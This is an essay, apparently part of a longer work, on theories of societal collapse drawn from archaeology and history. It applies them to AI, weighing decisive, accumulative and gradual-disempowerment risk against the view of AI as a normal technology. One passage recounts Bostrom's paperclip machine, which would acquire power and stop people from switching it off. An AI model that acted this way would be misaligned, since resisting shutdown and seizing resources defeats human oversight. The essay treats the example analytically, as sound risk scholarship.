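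They use "transformation" for change that is slower and less even. By this test, the Khmer Empire in Cambodia did not collapse in the fifteenth century CE. Its elite left Angkor, the old capital, but the empire continued with a different centre.

The eastern Roman, or Byzantine, Empire is a harder test of this view. Between 633 and 641 CE, it lost perhaps two-thirds of its territory and up to three-quarters of its revenue to Islamic invasions. It survived because mountains and harsh winters protected what remained, local elites stayed loyal and organised a cheap defence, and officials in Constantinople still collected and distributed resources efficiently. The smaller state also cost less to run. Haldon and colleagues find that it kept every feature of its earlier complexity except its size.

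They also argue that distance in time makes change look sudden. The Ottoman and Spanish empires weakened and broke up over two to three centuries. Historians have detailed records of each stage and do not usually call the process a collapse. Where records are sparse, writers can squeeze several generations into a few sentences, which makes a long process read like a single event.

The group does accept one collapse, that of the Classic Maya. Between about 780 and 950 CE, people abandoned almost all the most powerful cities of the central lowlands, in what are now Guatemala, Belize and southern Mexico. Rainfall improved soon afterwards, but the old political system did not return, and the interior was never widely resettled. The main changes took a little more than a century, so even this case only loosely meets the second condition.

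The third condition, that the consequences must be irreversible, is more questionable. It excludes any society that lost its government, cities and trade but later rebuilt them, which makes collapse rare partly by definition. Tainter's definition has no such requirement, so the loss of the Mycenaean palaces can count as a collapse even though Greece later had states again.

Karl Butzer, in *Collapse, environment, and society* (2012), also describes collapse as rarely abrupt, but finds that a slow collapse can include rapid failures. In Egypt, royal power broke down soon after the death of Pepi II, around 2184 BCE. About twenty weak kings followed in a couple of decades, and regional powers then fought for control. Butzer estimates that the first breakdown took a few decades and the whole collapse a century or more. Economic, political and food crises probably combined during the collapse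 to start "a downward spiral of cascading feedbacks".

Although Butzer criticised simple stories of collapse, he wrote that the Sea Peoples had destroyed every other state in the eastern Mediterranean before they attacked Egypt. Millek later challenged this picture.

Famous collapses are also a poor sample of what happens to societies under stress, so anyone who studies only the Maya or the Hittites will overestimate how often a shock ends in collapse. *Navigating polycrisis* compares 169 past crises by counting how many of 13 outcomes each one had, including assassination, civil war, mass death and the break-up of the state. Some crises had many of these outcomes, mostly at the same time, and a few had none that the sources record. Droughts and other environmental shocks did not always lead to a severe crisis.

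### Rapa Nui

Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, is the best-known case of a society that supposedly destroyed itself. In this account, about 15,000 people cut down the island's trees and exhausted its wildlife while they carved giant statues. Famine and war followed, and the population crashed in the 1600s. European visitors in the 1700s estimated that only 1,500 to 3,000 people lived there, which would mean the population had fallen by 80 to 90 per cent. In *That Old Devil Called Collapse* (2013), the archaeologist Guy Middleton called this parable of ecological collapse typical of how popular accounts misrepresent the subject.

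DNA can test whether the crash happened, because a population that shrinks sharply loses genetic variety, and the loss shows in its descendants' genomes. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains are in a Paris museum. These people lived after the supposed crash but probably before the disasters of the 1860s. The team used the way genetic variants occurred together to estimate past population size, and found that it was smallest about 28 generations, or 800 years, before the 15 people were born and then grew steadily.

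The researchers also simulated many possible population histories. All included a drop in population when settlers reached the island, and some included a second drop in the 1600s. They compared the DNA patterns from each simulation with the real ones. The simulations that matched best had no second drop and population growth below 0.3 per cent a year. Those in which the second drop left only 10 to 50 per cent of the population did not fit.

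Farming evidence also suggests that the island never held 15,000 people. The Hindu's *Rapa Nui genomes restore the real history of an old, troubled people* reports a separate estimate that islanders used less than one square kilometre for rock gardens, in which stones protect the crops. Earlier estimates ranged from 4 to 20 square kilometres. If islanders grew only sweet potatoes in these gardens, the population may have been below 4,000. In that case, it need not have crashed to reach the numbers that Europeans saw.

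The genetic result is strong evidence against the loss of half the population or more, but weaker evidence against a smaller fall. It also cannot show whether the island's political order broke down, which is what archaeologists usually mean by collapse. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues say their data cannot measure environmental damage either, and nobody disputes that people helped to remove the forest. Some researchers still use the word "collapse", as Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2020) did in the title of their paper, *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*.

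A well-documented population crash on Easter Island came later and had outside causes. In the 1860s Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the islanders. Smallpox then spread, and the population fell to about 110.

### What an emphasis on continuity can hide

Critics of the sceptics reply that "transformation" can make a disaster sound mild. Sharratt made a related point about the Americas in a review of aftermaths. Ronald Faulseit, in an introduction quoted in P2P Foundation's *Resilience and Revitalization After Collapse*, calls the choice between studying collapse and studying resilience an "unnecessary dichotomy", because both belong to the same process. A study of a whole region can show that a kingdom disappeared, while a closer look at its communities can show that a village inside it changed very little.

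How severe the events around 2200 BCE appear can depend on the scale at which they are studied. Haldon and colleagues find no real evidence of mass death in the societies that supposedly collapsed then, and point to people and customs that continued. But *Collapse and continuity*, a study of the northern Fertile Crescent, the farming country of northern Syria and its neighbours, finds that all three of its measures declined between about 2350 and 1950 BCE: urban sites, rural settlement, and the number of radiocarbon dates, a rough guide to population. The decline ended a long boom and may reflect people moving away or having fewer children. That is compatible with an absence of mass death, but "continuity" poorly describes a region that lost many of its towns and people.

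Two of the sceptical works disagree about the break-up of Egypt after Pepi II. Haldon and colleagues write that it was in no way disastrous, except for those with an interest in royal power. Butzer gives more weight to the tomb inscription of Ankhtifi, a provincial governor, which describes civil war, famine and starving people wandering the country. Such texts may exaggerate, as Knapp and Manning warned. But if even part of the inscription is accurate, the break-up hurt many people who had no stake in the court.

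### What the sceptics' view implies for AI

If the sceptics are right, the end of the Bronze Age is a weak precedent for an AI-triggered failure that quickly brings down most of the world's states. It is better evidence for an uneven crisis, in which some governments fall, some shrink and others carry on. An attack or fault involving AI might similarly leave one country unable to run its power grid or collect taxes while its neighbours kept functioning. Planners would then need to ask which places and services would fail, and for how long, as well as whether everything could fail at once.

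The sceptics do not offer general reassurance. McAnany and Yoffee stress that the past is both like and unlike the present, and Butzer says that historical models need adjustment before they are applied to modern problems. One difference is how people get their food. When the palace at Pylos burned, the independent farmers around it could keep growing cereals. Few people in a modern city could feed themselves if electronic payments and deliveries stopped.

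## The view that societies weaken from within

The Hittite kingdom survived a three-year drought in the 1490s BCE but fell around the time of a similar one three centuries later. It may have been weaker the second time. Some researchers think that in most collapses, a society used up its reserves or its unity over generations, and then a drought, invasion or revolt that it could once have survived brought it down. On this view, an AI-driven disruption that one country recovers from within a month might bring down the government of another.

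### Diminishing returns on complexity

Tainter argues that societies weaken through the way they solve problems. When they face floods, raids or food shortages, they usually add officials, soldiers, laws or canals. Every addition makes the society more complex and uses energy, which in a farming society means grain and labour. The first additions achieve a lot for the energy they use because people deal with the easiest problems first. Later ones use more energy and achieve less, until maintaining the whole system leaves little to spare for an emergency.

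Suppose a kingdom adds five layers of administration, one at a time. The invented figures below are in thousands of sacks of grain a year.

| Layer | Extra cost | Extra benefit | Net gain from this layer | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 12 | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| 3 | 15 | 20 | 5 | 53 |
| 4 | 20 | 12 | −8 | 45 |
| 5 | 26 | 5 | −21 | 24 |

Returns diminish from the second layer onwards, but the total surplus grows until the third. With three layers, the kingdom could absorb the loss of 50,000 sacks in a failed harvest, but not with four or five, even though its government would be larger and look stronger.

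Tainter argues that rulers add a fourth layer, even though three would be best by these figures, because new problems keep arriving. The fourth layer might be an army raised to stop an invasion that would otherwise destroy the kingdom, and the army still needs food and pay after the invasion is over.

McKenzie (2025) interviewed Tainter in *Fragile, impermanent things* about the Roman Empire, the case Tainter has studied most. In the third century CE the empire went through about 50 years of crisis and recovered by enlarging its government and army. Peasant farmers, about 90 per cent of the population, paid higher taxes just to keep things as they were. Eventually the empire could no longer defend itself against Germanic invaders.

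Tainter knows of only one complex society that saved itself by simplifying, the Byzantine Empire after the Arab conquests. It replaced its paid army with peasant militias, and most of its cities shrank to fortified hilltops. Tainter says the empire simplified because it had no choice, and he counts the change as a collapse. Haldon and colleagues think the empire kept every feature of its complexity except its size. If specialists cannot agree on whether such a well-known state lost its complexity, measuring the returns on complexity will be even harder.

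The theory is also difficult to refute. Tainter wrote that once returns decline, collapse becomes "a mathematical likelihood" that needs little more than time. A society that survives declining returns therefore doesn't disprove the theory, because it may still collapse later. Resilience's *The Tainterian dynamic and the advent of the ‘Great Simplification’* (2026) notes that early critics, including the anthropologist Edmund Leach, objected to how simple, universal and nearly inevitable the process seemed. A proper test would need figures for the costs and benefits of an administration before it fell, and few ancient states left any.

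### A model of a society with too many administrators

Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2024), in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, turned the theory into a computer simulation. Their society has 400 members, which stand for something like family lines. The program links any two of them with a probability of 2 per cent, so each has about eight links. All of them start as labourers, and the same steps then repeat:

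1. A random shock reduces the resource that labourers work with. The average loss is about 6 per cent, but a few shocks are much larger.
2. The labourers produce energy. Those linked to an administrator are more productive.
3. If energy per member falls below a fixed need, the society makes one well-connected labourer an administrator.
4. Administrators produce no energy themselves, and in the basic version they never go back to labouring.

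Total energy is

E = R(L^0.75 + 1.05 × C^0.75)

where R is the resource left after the shock, L is the number of labourers with no link to an administrator, and C is the number with at least one. The power of 0.75 means that each extra labourer in a group adds less than the one before. The 1.05 is a 5 per cent bonus for coordinated work.

The researchers also derived equations for the average course of the simulation. With the standard settings and no shock, these equations give the following results:

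| Administrators | Energy per member (need = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.15 |
| 40 | 1.13 |
| 80 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.64 |
| 300 | 0.37 |

With 20 administrators the society has a margin of 15 per cent, and only about one shock in eight is large enough to force another appointment. But appointments are permanent, so the administration keeps growing and the margin shrinks. At about 80 administrators the society cannot meet its needs even without a shock. From then on it appoints another administrator at every step, and each appointment makes it poorer, until no labourers remain.

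Most of the early gain, though, comes from the formula, which applies diminishing returns to the two groups of labourers separately, so splitting the workforce raises output by itself. Even without the 5 per cent bonus, 20 administrators would increase energy by 13 per cent. The model is therefore a poor guide to what real administrators contribute.

Smaller shocks and a lower energy need delay the collapse, but the researchers found that a larger bonus for coordinated work delays it most. Letting members switch roles at random can prevent collapse, because it returns some administrators to labour. If on average at least one member switches at each step, only a series of large shocks is likely to destroy the society. But a society can survive in this model without enough energy, because the researchers count it as collapsed only when its energy reaches zero. When 2 per cent of members switched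 at each step, the society lasted through a 5,000-step run on about half the energy it needed.

Some societies lasted indefinitely with little or no switching, because their random links had left them divided into separate groups. New administrators come only from labourers already linked to an administrator, so over-administration could not spread from group to group. This is a small example of modularity, the division of a system into parts that can work when cut off from one another.

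Schunck and colleagues admit that the ban on administrators returning to work leaves collapse "hardwired into the system". They defend the ban by citing Tainter's finding that past societies rarely solved problems by simplifying. The simulation shows how much the theory depends on that finding, but it cannot test whether the finding is true.

### AI as a cheaper solution or another layer to maintain

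Tainter has been reluctant to apply his theory to current events. In March 2026 he discussed AI on a podcast, The Puck's *Complexity, Energy, and the Fragility of Modern Civilization* (2026). The episode's description lists topics including whether AI and innovation could help the world grow out of its debts and why technological breakthroughs may be getting harder. It also summarises his general view that most solutions only delay deeper problems.

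On a hopeful reading, AI lowers the cost of solving problems. The economist David Autor (2024) argues that it could let more workers with basic training make decisions now left to doctors, lawyers and other experts, and that this could help restore middle-skilled, middle-class work in the United States. In the kingdom example, using AI this way would reduce the figures in the cost column, and a fourth or fifth layer might pay for itself.

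Research is a good place to look for such an effect, because Tainter has measured diminishing returns there. According to Utah State University, where he worked, a study of three million patents found that research teams had grown much larger since the mid-1970s, while the number of patents per inventor had fallen steeply. Tainter concluded that, "barring unforeseen developments", innovation was becoming either unproductive or unaffordable. AI that does research could be such a development. Tainter told McKenzie that he had failed to foresee an earlier one, when fracking relieved the oil shortage. During the crisis of 2008 and 2009, with oil at up to $140 a barrel, he had thought the end might be coming.

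The pessimistic reading is that AI adds another layer of complexity that takes resources to maintain. The indi.ca blog post *How AI Is A Sign Of Collapse* uses Tainter's theory to argue that AI and similar inventions merely complicate existing technology and so make civilisation more fragile. That goes too far, because a complicated invention can still save more resources than it uses. A stronger argument starts from the energy and other resources AI needs, including chips, electricity and people to secure and supervise it. Tainter also thinks societies cannot keep their consumption down for long, because they eventually need the saved resources to solve new problems. If he is right, solving problems with fewer resources might lead to more complexity rather than larger reserves.

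Both readings can be true of the same tax authority. If it adds AI and keeps its staff, it pays for both. If it dismisses the staff, it saves money but loses the people who could do the work when the software fails. Lower costs therefore make the authority safer only if it keeps some of the savings as reserves, including people who can work without AI.

### Too many candidates for too few positions

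Tainter says most Roman emperors acted rationally but faced problems they could not solve, and he does not blame collapse on bad leadership. The Russian-American researcher Peter Turchin, by contrast, thinks rivalry among the powerful is central. His theory builds on the sociologist Jack Goldstone's study of state breakdown in early modern England, France, Turkey and China. It attributes political instability to a combination of falling living standards, a state running out of money, and elite overproduction, Turchin's term for when more people want positions of power and status than the society can provide.

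Turchin thinks poor people rarely overthrow a government without organisers, who often come from among the educated people who failed to get the positions they expected. He calls these organisers counter-elites and points out that many revolutionaries, including Robespierre, Lenin and Castro, were lawyers. His theory gives the probability of a crisis, but not its trigger. According to *Elite overproduction*, an encyclopedia entry, Turchin compares the process to dead wood building up in a forest, which makes a great fire predictable even though what will start it is not.

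AI could weaken societies from within by displacing professionals. Turchin's main example, in *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, is American lawyers, whose number rose from 1.5 per 1,000 people in 1970 to 4 in 2010. By then their starting salaries had split into two groups. In more recent figures, about a quarter of new lawyers earned around $190,000 and about half earned around $60,000, with almost none in between, and many owed $160,000 or more. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44 per cent of legal work, and expects a large destabilising shock over roughly a decade.

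A modest loss of jobs can greatly increase the number of disappointed candidates. If 1,200 people compete for 1,000 professional posts, 200 miss out. If AI removes a fifth of the posts, 400 miss out, twice as many. Small Wars Journal (2025) draws on Turchin to warn that a collapse in elite employment could be politically catastrophic for the United States.

The two theories conflict here. If AI lets nurses do some of the work of doctors, a complex society needs fewer resources to run, which Tainter would count as a relief. But it also makes the doctors' training less valuable, which in Turchin's theory creates rivals to the existing order. Turchin thinks governments can reduce the danger, for example by creating jobs and stopping the flow of wealth from workers to the rich. He cites American reforms from the Progressive Era to the New Deal as evidence that this can happen peacefully.

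Mounk, in *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, rejects the theory as "conceptually confused and empirically false". It is hard to say who counts as a would-be member of the elite, because a law graduate who settles for a modest salary is not necessarily seeking power, let alone revolution. A reader of Turchin's article objected that the United States has neither a large enough young generation nor a revolutionary story to unite it. Turchin agreed that the number of people of the most "dangerous" age was falling, but replied that their number was not the main cause of instability. On the lack of a revolutionary story, the reader quoted Goldstone, who now thinks his original study understated ideology's role in causing revolutions.

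The theory has rarely been tested. In *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026) reviewed research in cliodynamics, the field Turchin founded to model history mathematically. Of the 35 works they found that were mainly about this theory, 16 applied it to particular cases and only two set out to test it. One of these, which Turchin co-wrote, assessed his 2010 forecast of growing instability in the United States and western Europe over the following decade, and judged that it had come true. The reviewers say that one correct forecast cannot establish a whole research programme.

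### Inequality and the concentration of power

Luke Kemp, who joined Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2018, puts more weight on domination. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025) he calls states "Goliaths", after the biblical giant whom a boy killed with a slingstone, because they look strong but have hidden weaknesses. *Humanity's Endgame*, an interview and review by Wismayer, describes Kemp's account of how states originate. Rulers need resources that they can see, store and seize, such as grain, as well as weapons that a few people can control and land that is hard to leave.

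Once in place, such rulers take more and more, and rivals compete with them for status. Inequality and violence grow. Rulers preoccupied with keeping power then mishandle a drought or a rebellion, and the state falls. Kemp also mentions that men who had failed the civil service examinations led several rebellions in dynastic China, and Turchin's theory would predict leaders of this kind.

One of Kemp's examples is Çatalhöyük, a very early town in what is now Turkey. For about 1,000 years its houses were similar in size, and men and women ate the same food and did the same work. In the seventh millennium BCE the houses became more unequal. Economists estimate that the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, doubled in three centuries. Within a few more centuries people had left the town.

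Kemp finds signs of growing inequality, such as richer graves and larger monuments, before almost every decline he examined. But a society that is growing richer may also build monuments, and nearly all complex societies seem to be unequal. To know whether inequality causes collapse, researchers need to take societies that became more unequal and compare those that fell with those that lasted. Many other causes could have acted during the gap of centuries at Çatalhöyük.

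Kemp sees today's world as a single "Global Goliath". The powerful can now seize data as well as grain and fuel, and can monopolise weapons such as autonomous drones. Mass surveillance makes it harder to escape their control. Kemp also imagines a "Silicon Goliath", in which algorithms help rulers crush democracy and freedom. As a remedy, he proposes that randomly chosen citizens make major decisions and that no one hold more than $10 million.

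It is not clear that AI used in this way would make collapse more likely. If concentrated power leads to bad decisions, a state that relies on AI surveillance may handle the next shock badly. But surveillance could let the state stop the kind of rebellion that brought down earlier rulers. The result might be a lasting tyranny, which would be a different kind of disaster from collapse.

### Whether states become more fragile with age

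If societies weaken from within, older states should be more likely to fall than younger ones. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues tested this in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), using methods from the study of human lifespans. They estimated how a state's risk of ending changed with its age, using 324 premodern states from the past five thousand years.

The risk that a state would fall rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off, so a state that had lasted 150 years was more likely to fall in the next decade than one that had lasted 20. In humans the risk of death doubles every six or seven years, so almost no one lives far beyond 100, whereas a few states lasted for millennia. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, the pattern was similar in Europe, the Americas and China.

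The rise in risk over a state's first 200 years is good evidence that something within states changes with time. Differences in how fragile states are from the start cannot explain it, because fragile states tend to fall early and leave the sturdier ones behind, which would make the risk fall with age. Such differences might help to explain why the risk stops rising after 200 years.

The cause of the pattern is less certain. The researchers suggest environmental damage and growing inequality, but the study did not test either. Rising administrative costs or elite rivalry would also fit. Kemp co-wrote the study, so the similar pattern he describes in interviews about *Goliath's Curse* is not independent support for it.

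A state can also end without its society collapsing. States in the study ended through coups and conquests as well as disasters. A new dynasty may take over the old one's officials, taxes and cities, leaving the society almost as complex as before. The study is therefore better evidence of how long governments last than of how often societies collapse.

### Slower recovery before Pueblo transformations

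A more direct sign of weakness is slow recovery from ordinary setbacks. Researchers call this loss of speed critical slowing down. A weakened society is like a ball in a shallow bowl. When pushed, the ball rolls back to the bottom more slowly than it would in a steep bowl, and a slightly harder push may send it over the edge.

Weakening from within leaves a trace in yearly records. Suppose a society carries a fraction f of each year's disturbance into the next year. After five years, almost nothing remains of a disturbance if f is 0.2, but about a third remains if f is 0.8. When f is higher, each year looks more like the one before, and the swings grow because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded. With random shocks of variance s², the variance of the record is s² / (1 − f²), which is 1.04s² when f is 0.2 and 2.78s² when f is 0.8.

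In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) looked for both signs in the south-western United States between about 500 and 1300 CE. Tree rings in old building timbers show when people felled each tree, so the team measured construction by counting the trees felled each year. Construction slumped five times in these centuries. Most of the slumps came as people were changing where they lived and how they built houses and made pottery.

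Before four of the five slumps, each year's construction became more like the previous year's, and the swings became larger. The team compared the first trend with those in 1,000 randomised series and estimated the probability of such a result arising by chance at 0.0038. Bad weather alone does not explain the slumps. Poor years for maize occurred in every period without ending it, and construction was already falling before the drought of the mid-1100s. Signs of violence also increased towards the end of three of the periods.

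The exception was the last slump, which began in the 1270s during a severe turn in the climate. It ended with all the remaining farmers leaving the Four Corners area, where Utah, Colorado, Arizona and New Mexico now meet. So the most complete breakdown came without the warning signs. The short period before it makes a trend hard to detect, but Scheffer and colleagues also think this breakdown may have been of a different kind. Their study supports the idea that societies can become fragile before they change, but doesn't rule out that a large enough shock can empty a region that showed no sign of weakening.

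Felled trees are also only indirect evidence of social unrest. The team assumes that fear and distrust affected how much people built, which is plausible but cannot be confirmed from the timbers. They considered whether people had begun to repeat what they did the year before, which would make successive years more alike but would not explain the larger swings in building.

### Disputes over turning history into data

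To compare hundreds of societies, researchers must first turn historical evidence into entries in a table. The best-known database of this kind is Seshat, which Turchin helped to found and Kemp also used. Of the 127 works on cliodynamics that Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos reviewed, Turchin was an author of 44, and 38 used, described or discussed Seshat, so errors in the database could affect much of the field.

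This happened with a 2019 study in *Nature*, co-written by several of Seshat's creators, which reported that complex societies appeared before belief in gods who punish wrongdoing. Other researchers then found that most of the relevant entries were missing and that the study had treated them as evidence that no such belief existed. When they used only the known entries, or filled the gaps by a standard method, the result reversed. *Nature* retracted the study in 2021.

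Researchers studying collapse run the same risk, because a table can easily list trade, schools or taxes as having ended when only the written records of them stopped.

Some critics object to the approach itself. Historians argue that an account based on a handful of variables leaves out the chance events and local circumstances that often explain what happened. Others point out that two things may rise and fall together in many societies without one causing the other. Still others doubt that researchers can measure concepts such as elite overproduction consistently.

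Turchin replies that large groups can behave predictably even when individuals do not, just as the laws of thermodynamics hold for a gas even though no one can follow a single molecule. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a gas contains vast numbers of nearly identical molecules, while historians have a few hundred very different states, many of which copied or conquered one another.

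A better defence is that researchers in the field correct mistakes and reject ideas. After the retraction, they retested the claim about gods, and others have developed a correction for the bias in surviving evidence towards some societies. Turchin and a colleague modelled whether exhausted soil could explain the booms and crashes of early farming populations, and concluded that it could not.

These criticisms apply to some of the evidence for internal weakening more than the rest. Kemp's signs of inequality depend heavily on judgements about what a large house or a rich grave means. The study of 324 states relies on little more than the dates when each state began and ended, although historians can disagree about those too. The criticisms affect the Pueblo study least, because its main data are the years in which people cut down trees.

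## The dispute over whether AI could bring about a collapse

Some writers on AI fear a single overwhelming disaster, and others fear a long weakening followed by a breakdown. A third group fears that people will lose control of institutions that keep working. Critics of all three views think societies will adapt to AI as they adapted to electricity.

Much of this writing concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. A collapse can be much less severe, since a society may later recover from it. An argument that fails to show that AI poses an existential risk may therefore still show that it could cause a collapse.

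### One great blow or many smaller harms

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls the more familiar fear the decisive hypothesis, in which an AI system far more intelligent than people causes a sudden event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The standard example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Even without hating people, it would have reason to acquire more computers and factories and to stop anyone from switching it off, because these would help it make paperclips, and each gain in power would make the next one easier.

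Archaeology has no close match for a collapse brought about by AI. The nearest is the old account of the Sea Peoples destroying one kingdom after another, but Millek's review of the burned cities has weakened that account.

Kasirzadeh thinks researchers have neglected another route to collapse. Under the accumulative hypothesis, different AI systems damage different parts of society, and the damage in one part worsens the damage in others. Society may partly recover at times, but over the years it gets worse at correcting its problems, until a shock it could once have survived brings it down. The decline resembles the archaeologists' accounts of weakening from within, and the final breakdown resembles a cascade.

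Her illustration is set in 2040. AI assistants have filled public debate with fake videos and tailored propaganda. Criminals break into household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier germs. Governments, including democratic ones, watch people so closely that they censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into a Western and a Chinese-centred bloc. The catastrophe then unfolds in six steps:

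1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once and blacks them out.
2. Financial markets, which were already unstable, crash. Protests and riots follow.
3. Years of disinformation have left people too divided and distrustful to restore order.
4. Faults in AI systems that were minor in normal times become serious, and disrupt hospitals and communications.
5. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.
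6. So many essential systems have failed together that the collapse may be irreversible.

The first step is a common-cause failure, because one attack disables all the grids and no grid brings down another. The later steps form a cascade. The third step is the most useful part of the scenario because it shows how a harm that looks unrelated to electricity could make a blackout harder to end.

The trigger is a weak point in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a society that AI has already weakened, but the trigger is a simultaneous attack on three continents, which is not modest and might devastate a healthy society too. Showing that the earlier harms matter would require comparing the effects of the same attack with and without them. The computer simulations that Kasirzadeh recommends could begin to do this.

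She also considers the objection that past collapses were neither permanent nor the end of humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supplies everywhere. The disruption is good evidence that damage can spread further now, but poor evidence that people could not rebuild, since the pandemic did not bring down the world's governments.

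### Losing influence without a collapse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a disaster that could happen while the economy grows and basic services keep running. They give two reasons why governments and markets serve people even moderately well. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that firms depend on workers and customers, and states depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, payments for labour make up about 60 per cent of national output.

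If AI can do the same work better or more cheaply, firms and states that keep relying on people will lose out to those that do not. Firms and states will then need people less and be under less pressure to treat them well. This can happen without any AI system rebelling or anyone planning it.

The researchers compare the result to rentier states, which depend mainly on income such as oil revenue. Rulers there can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and give less attention to everyone else. A state that taxed AI profits instead of wages could do the same, and its automated police would not refuse orders.

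Solving the problem in one place may also move it to another. If a government shares out AI profits to support people without work, they will depend on a government that no longer needs them for revenue.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay comfortable but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials until many of them cannot afford necessities, even though the economy as a whole is rich.

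Neither outcome has to be a collapse, because society could become more complex throughout. The closest archaeological view is Kemp's, in which rulers take more and more from everyone else, though in his account the state eventually falls. Kulveit and colleagues argue that past systems needed people to run, so they collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, and that AI could remove this limit. The government would then survive while people lost their place in it, unlike at Pylos, where the palace government disappeared after the fire and the farmers may have carried on.

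*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts Kasirzadeh's theory and this one under one heading, gradual loss of control. For the study of collapse they are better kept apart, because the process Kasirzadeh describes ends in breakdown and the other may not. The two processes could still happen in sequence, since a state that had replaced its officials and soldiers with AI would have few people to take over if the AI failed.

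In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the Czech researcher Jedlička (2026) objects that both theories portray people as too passive. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers wrecked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise more effectively than the textile workers did. Jedlička also expects the effects to differ between the United States, China and the European Union, because their laws and institutions differ. Such differences would fit the uneven crises that sceptical archaeologists describe.

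He exaggerates when he writes that both theories include only feedback that makes things worse. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, elections and revolts before arguing that AI would weaken them. They think an AI-equipped state might detect unrest and stop it before it grew.

Public resistance may not make a collapse less likely, either. Jedlička thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a bank run can ruin a sound bank. If he is right, resistance could slow a dangerous technology, start a serious conflict, or both.

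### The argument that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect a much less dramatic future. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They argue that AI may transform society, but over decades, and that people can remain in control of it.

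A new AI capability changes little until companies turn it into products and people reorganise their work around them. Electricity had little measurable effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

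Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals had reason to be cautious. One tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

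Institutions also learn from failures. In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices plunged suddenly, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new rules, including circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast.

This view is closest to that of archaeologists who stress resilience and point to survivors such as the Byzantine Empire.

The figures on AI use are more than two years old and predate today's AI agents. But even slow adoption would not rule out the disaster Kasirzadeh describes, which also builds up slowly. Cities took decades to become dependent on electricity, but they are as dependent on it as if they had adopted it quickly. Slow change gives people time to prepare, though they may not use it.

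Other critics reject the forecast itself. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the forecast's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can keep it under control without first making sure it has the right goals.

The journalist Derek Thompson takes a middle position. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he asks whether AI is normal. He agrees that its effects on jobs have been slow so far, but he is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. He thinks the danger may justify stopping companies from selling some products.

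Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They concede that an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their case against expecting a disaster therefore depends on resilience and on whether defenders can keep up with attackers. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted security tests of hospitals, schools and power grids, and to improve the screening of orders for synthetic biological material. They argue that restricting dangerous models would gain a few months at most, because freely available models are only a few months behind the best ones.

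They also admit that governments have done little so far to build resilience. Resilience is a sensible policy whichever theory is right, but security tests can protect hospitals only if someone funds them.

### Testing the argument link by link

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, offer a way to compare these claims. They divide a disaster into a chain of events and require separate evidence for each one. For example, evidence that AI can help someone attack a power station does not show that the resulting blackout would spread.

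| Link | Kasirzadeh's scenario | What the evidence would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Cyberattack on three continents' grids | AI makes an attack on this scale possible |
| Real-world effects | Continent-wide blackouts | The attack stops the supply of power, not just office computers |
| Spread | Market crashes and riots | Each failure helps to cause the next |
| Failed intervention | Distrust and AI faults hinder repairs | Engineers and governments cannot contain the damage in time |
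| Catastrophe | Worldwide breakdown and war | Many countries lose essential institutions |
| Failed recovery | Possibly irreversible collapse | Survivors cannot rebuild |

Sienicki and Sienicki warn that real events may skip links or combine several. The last link can also be weaker for a collapse in the archaeological sense, since the losses must outlast a short emergency but need not be permanent.

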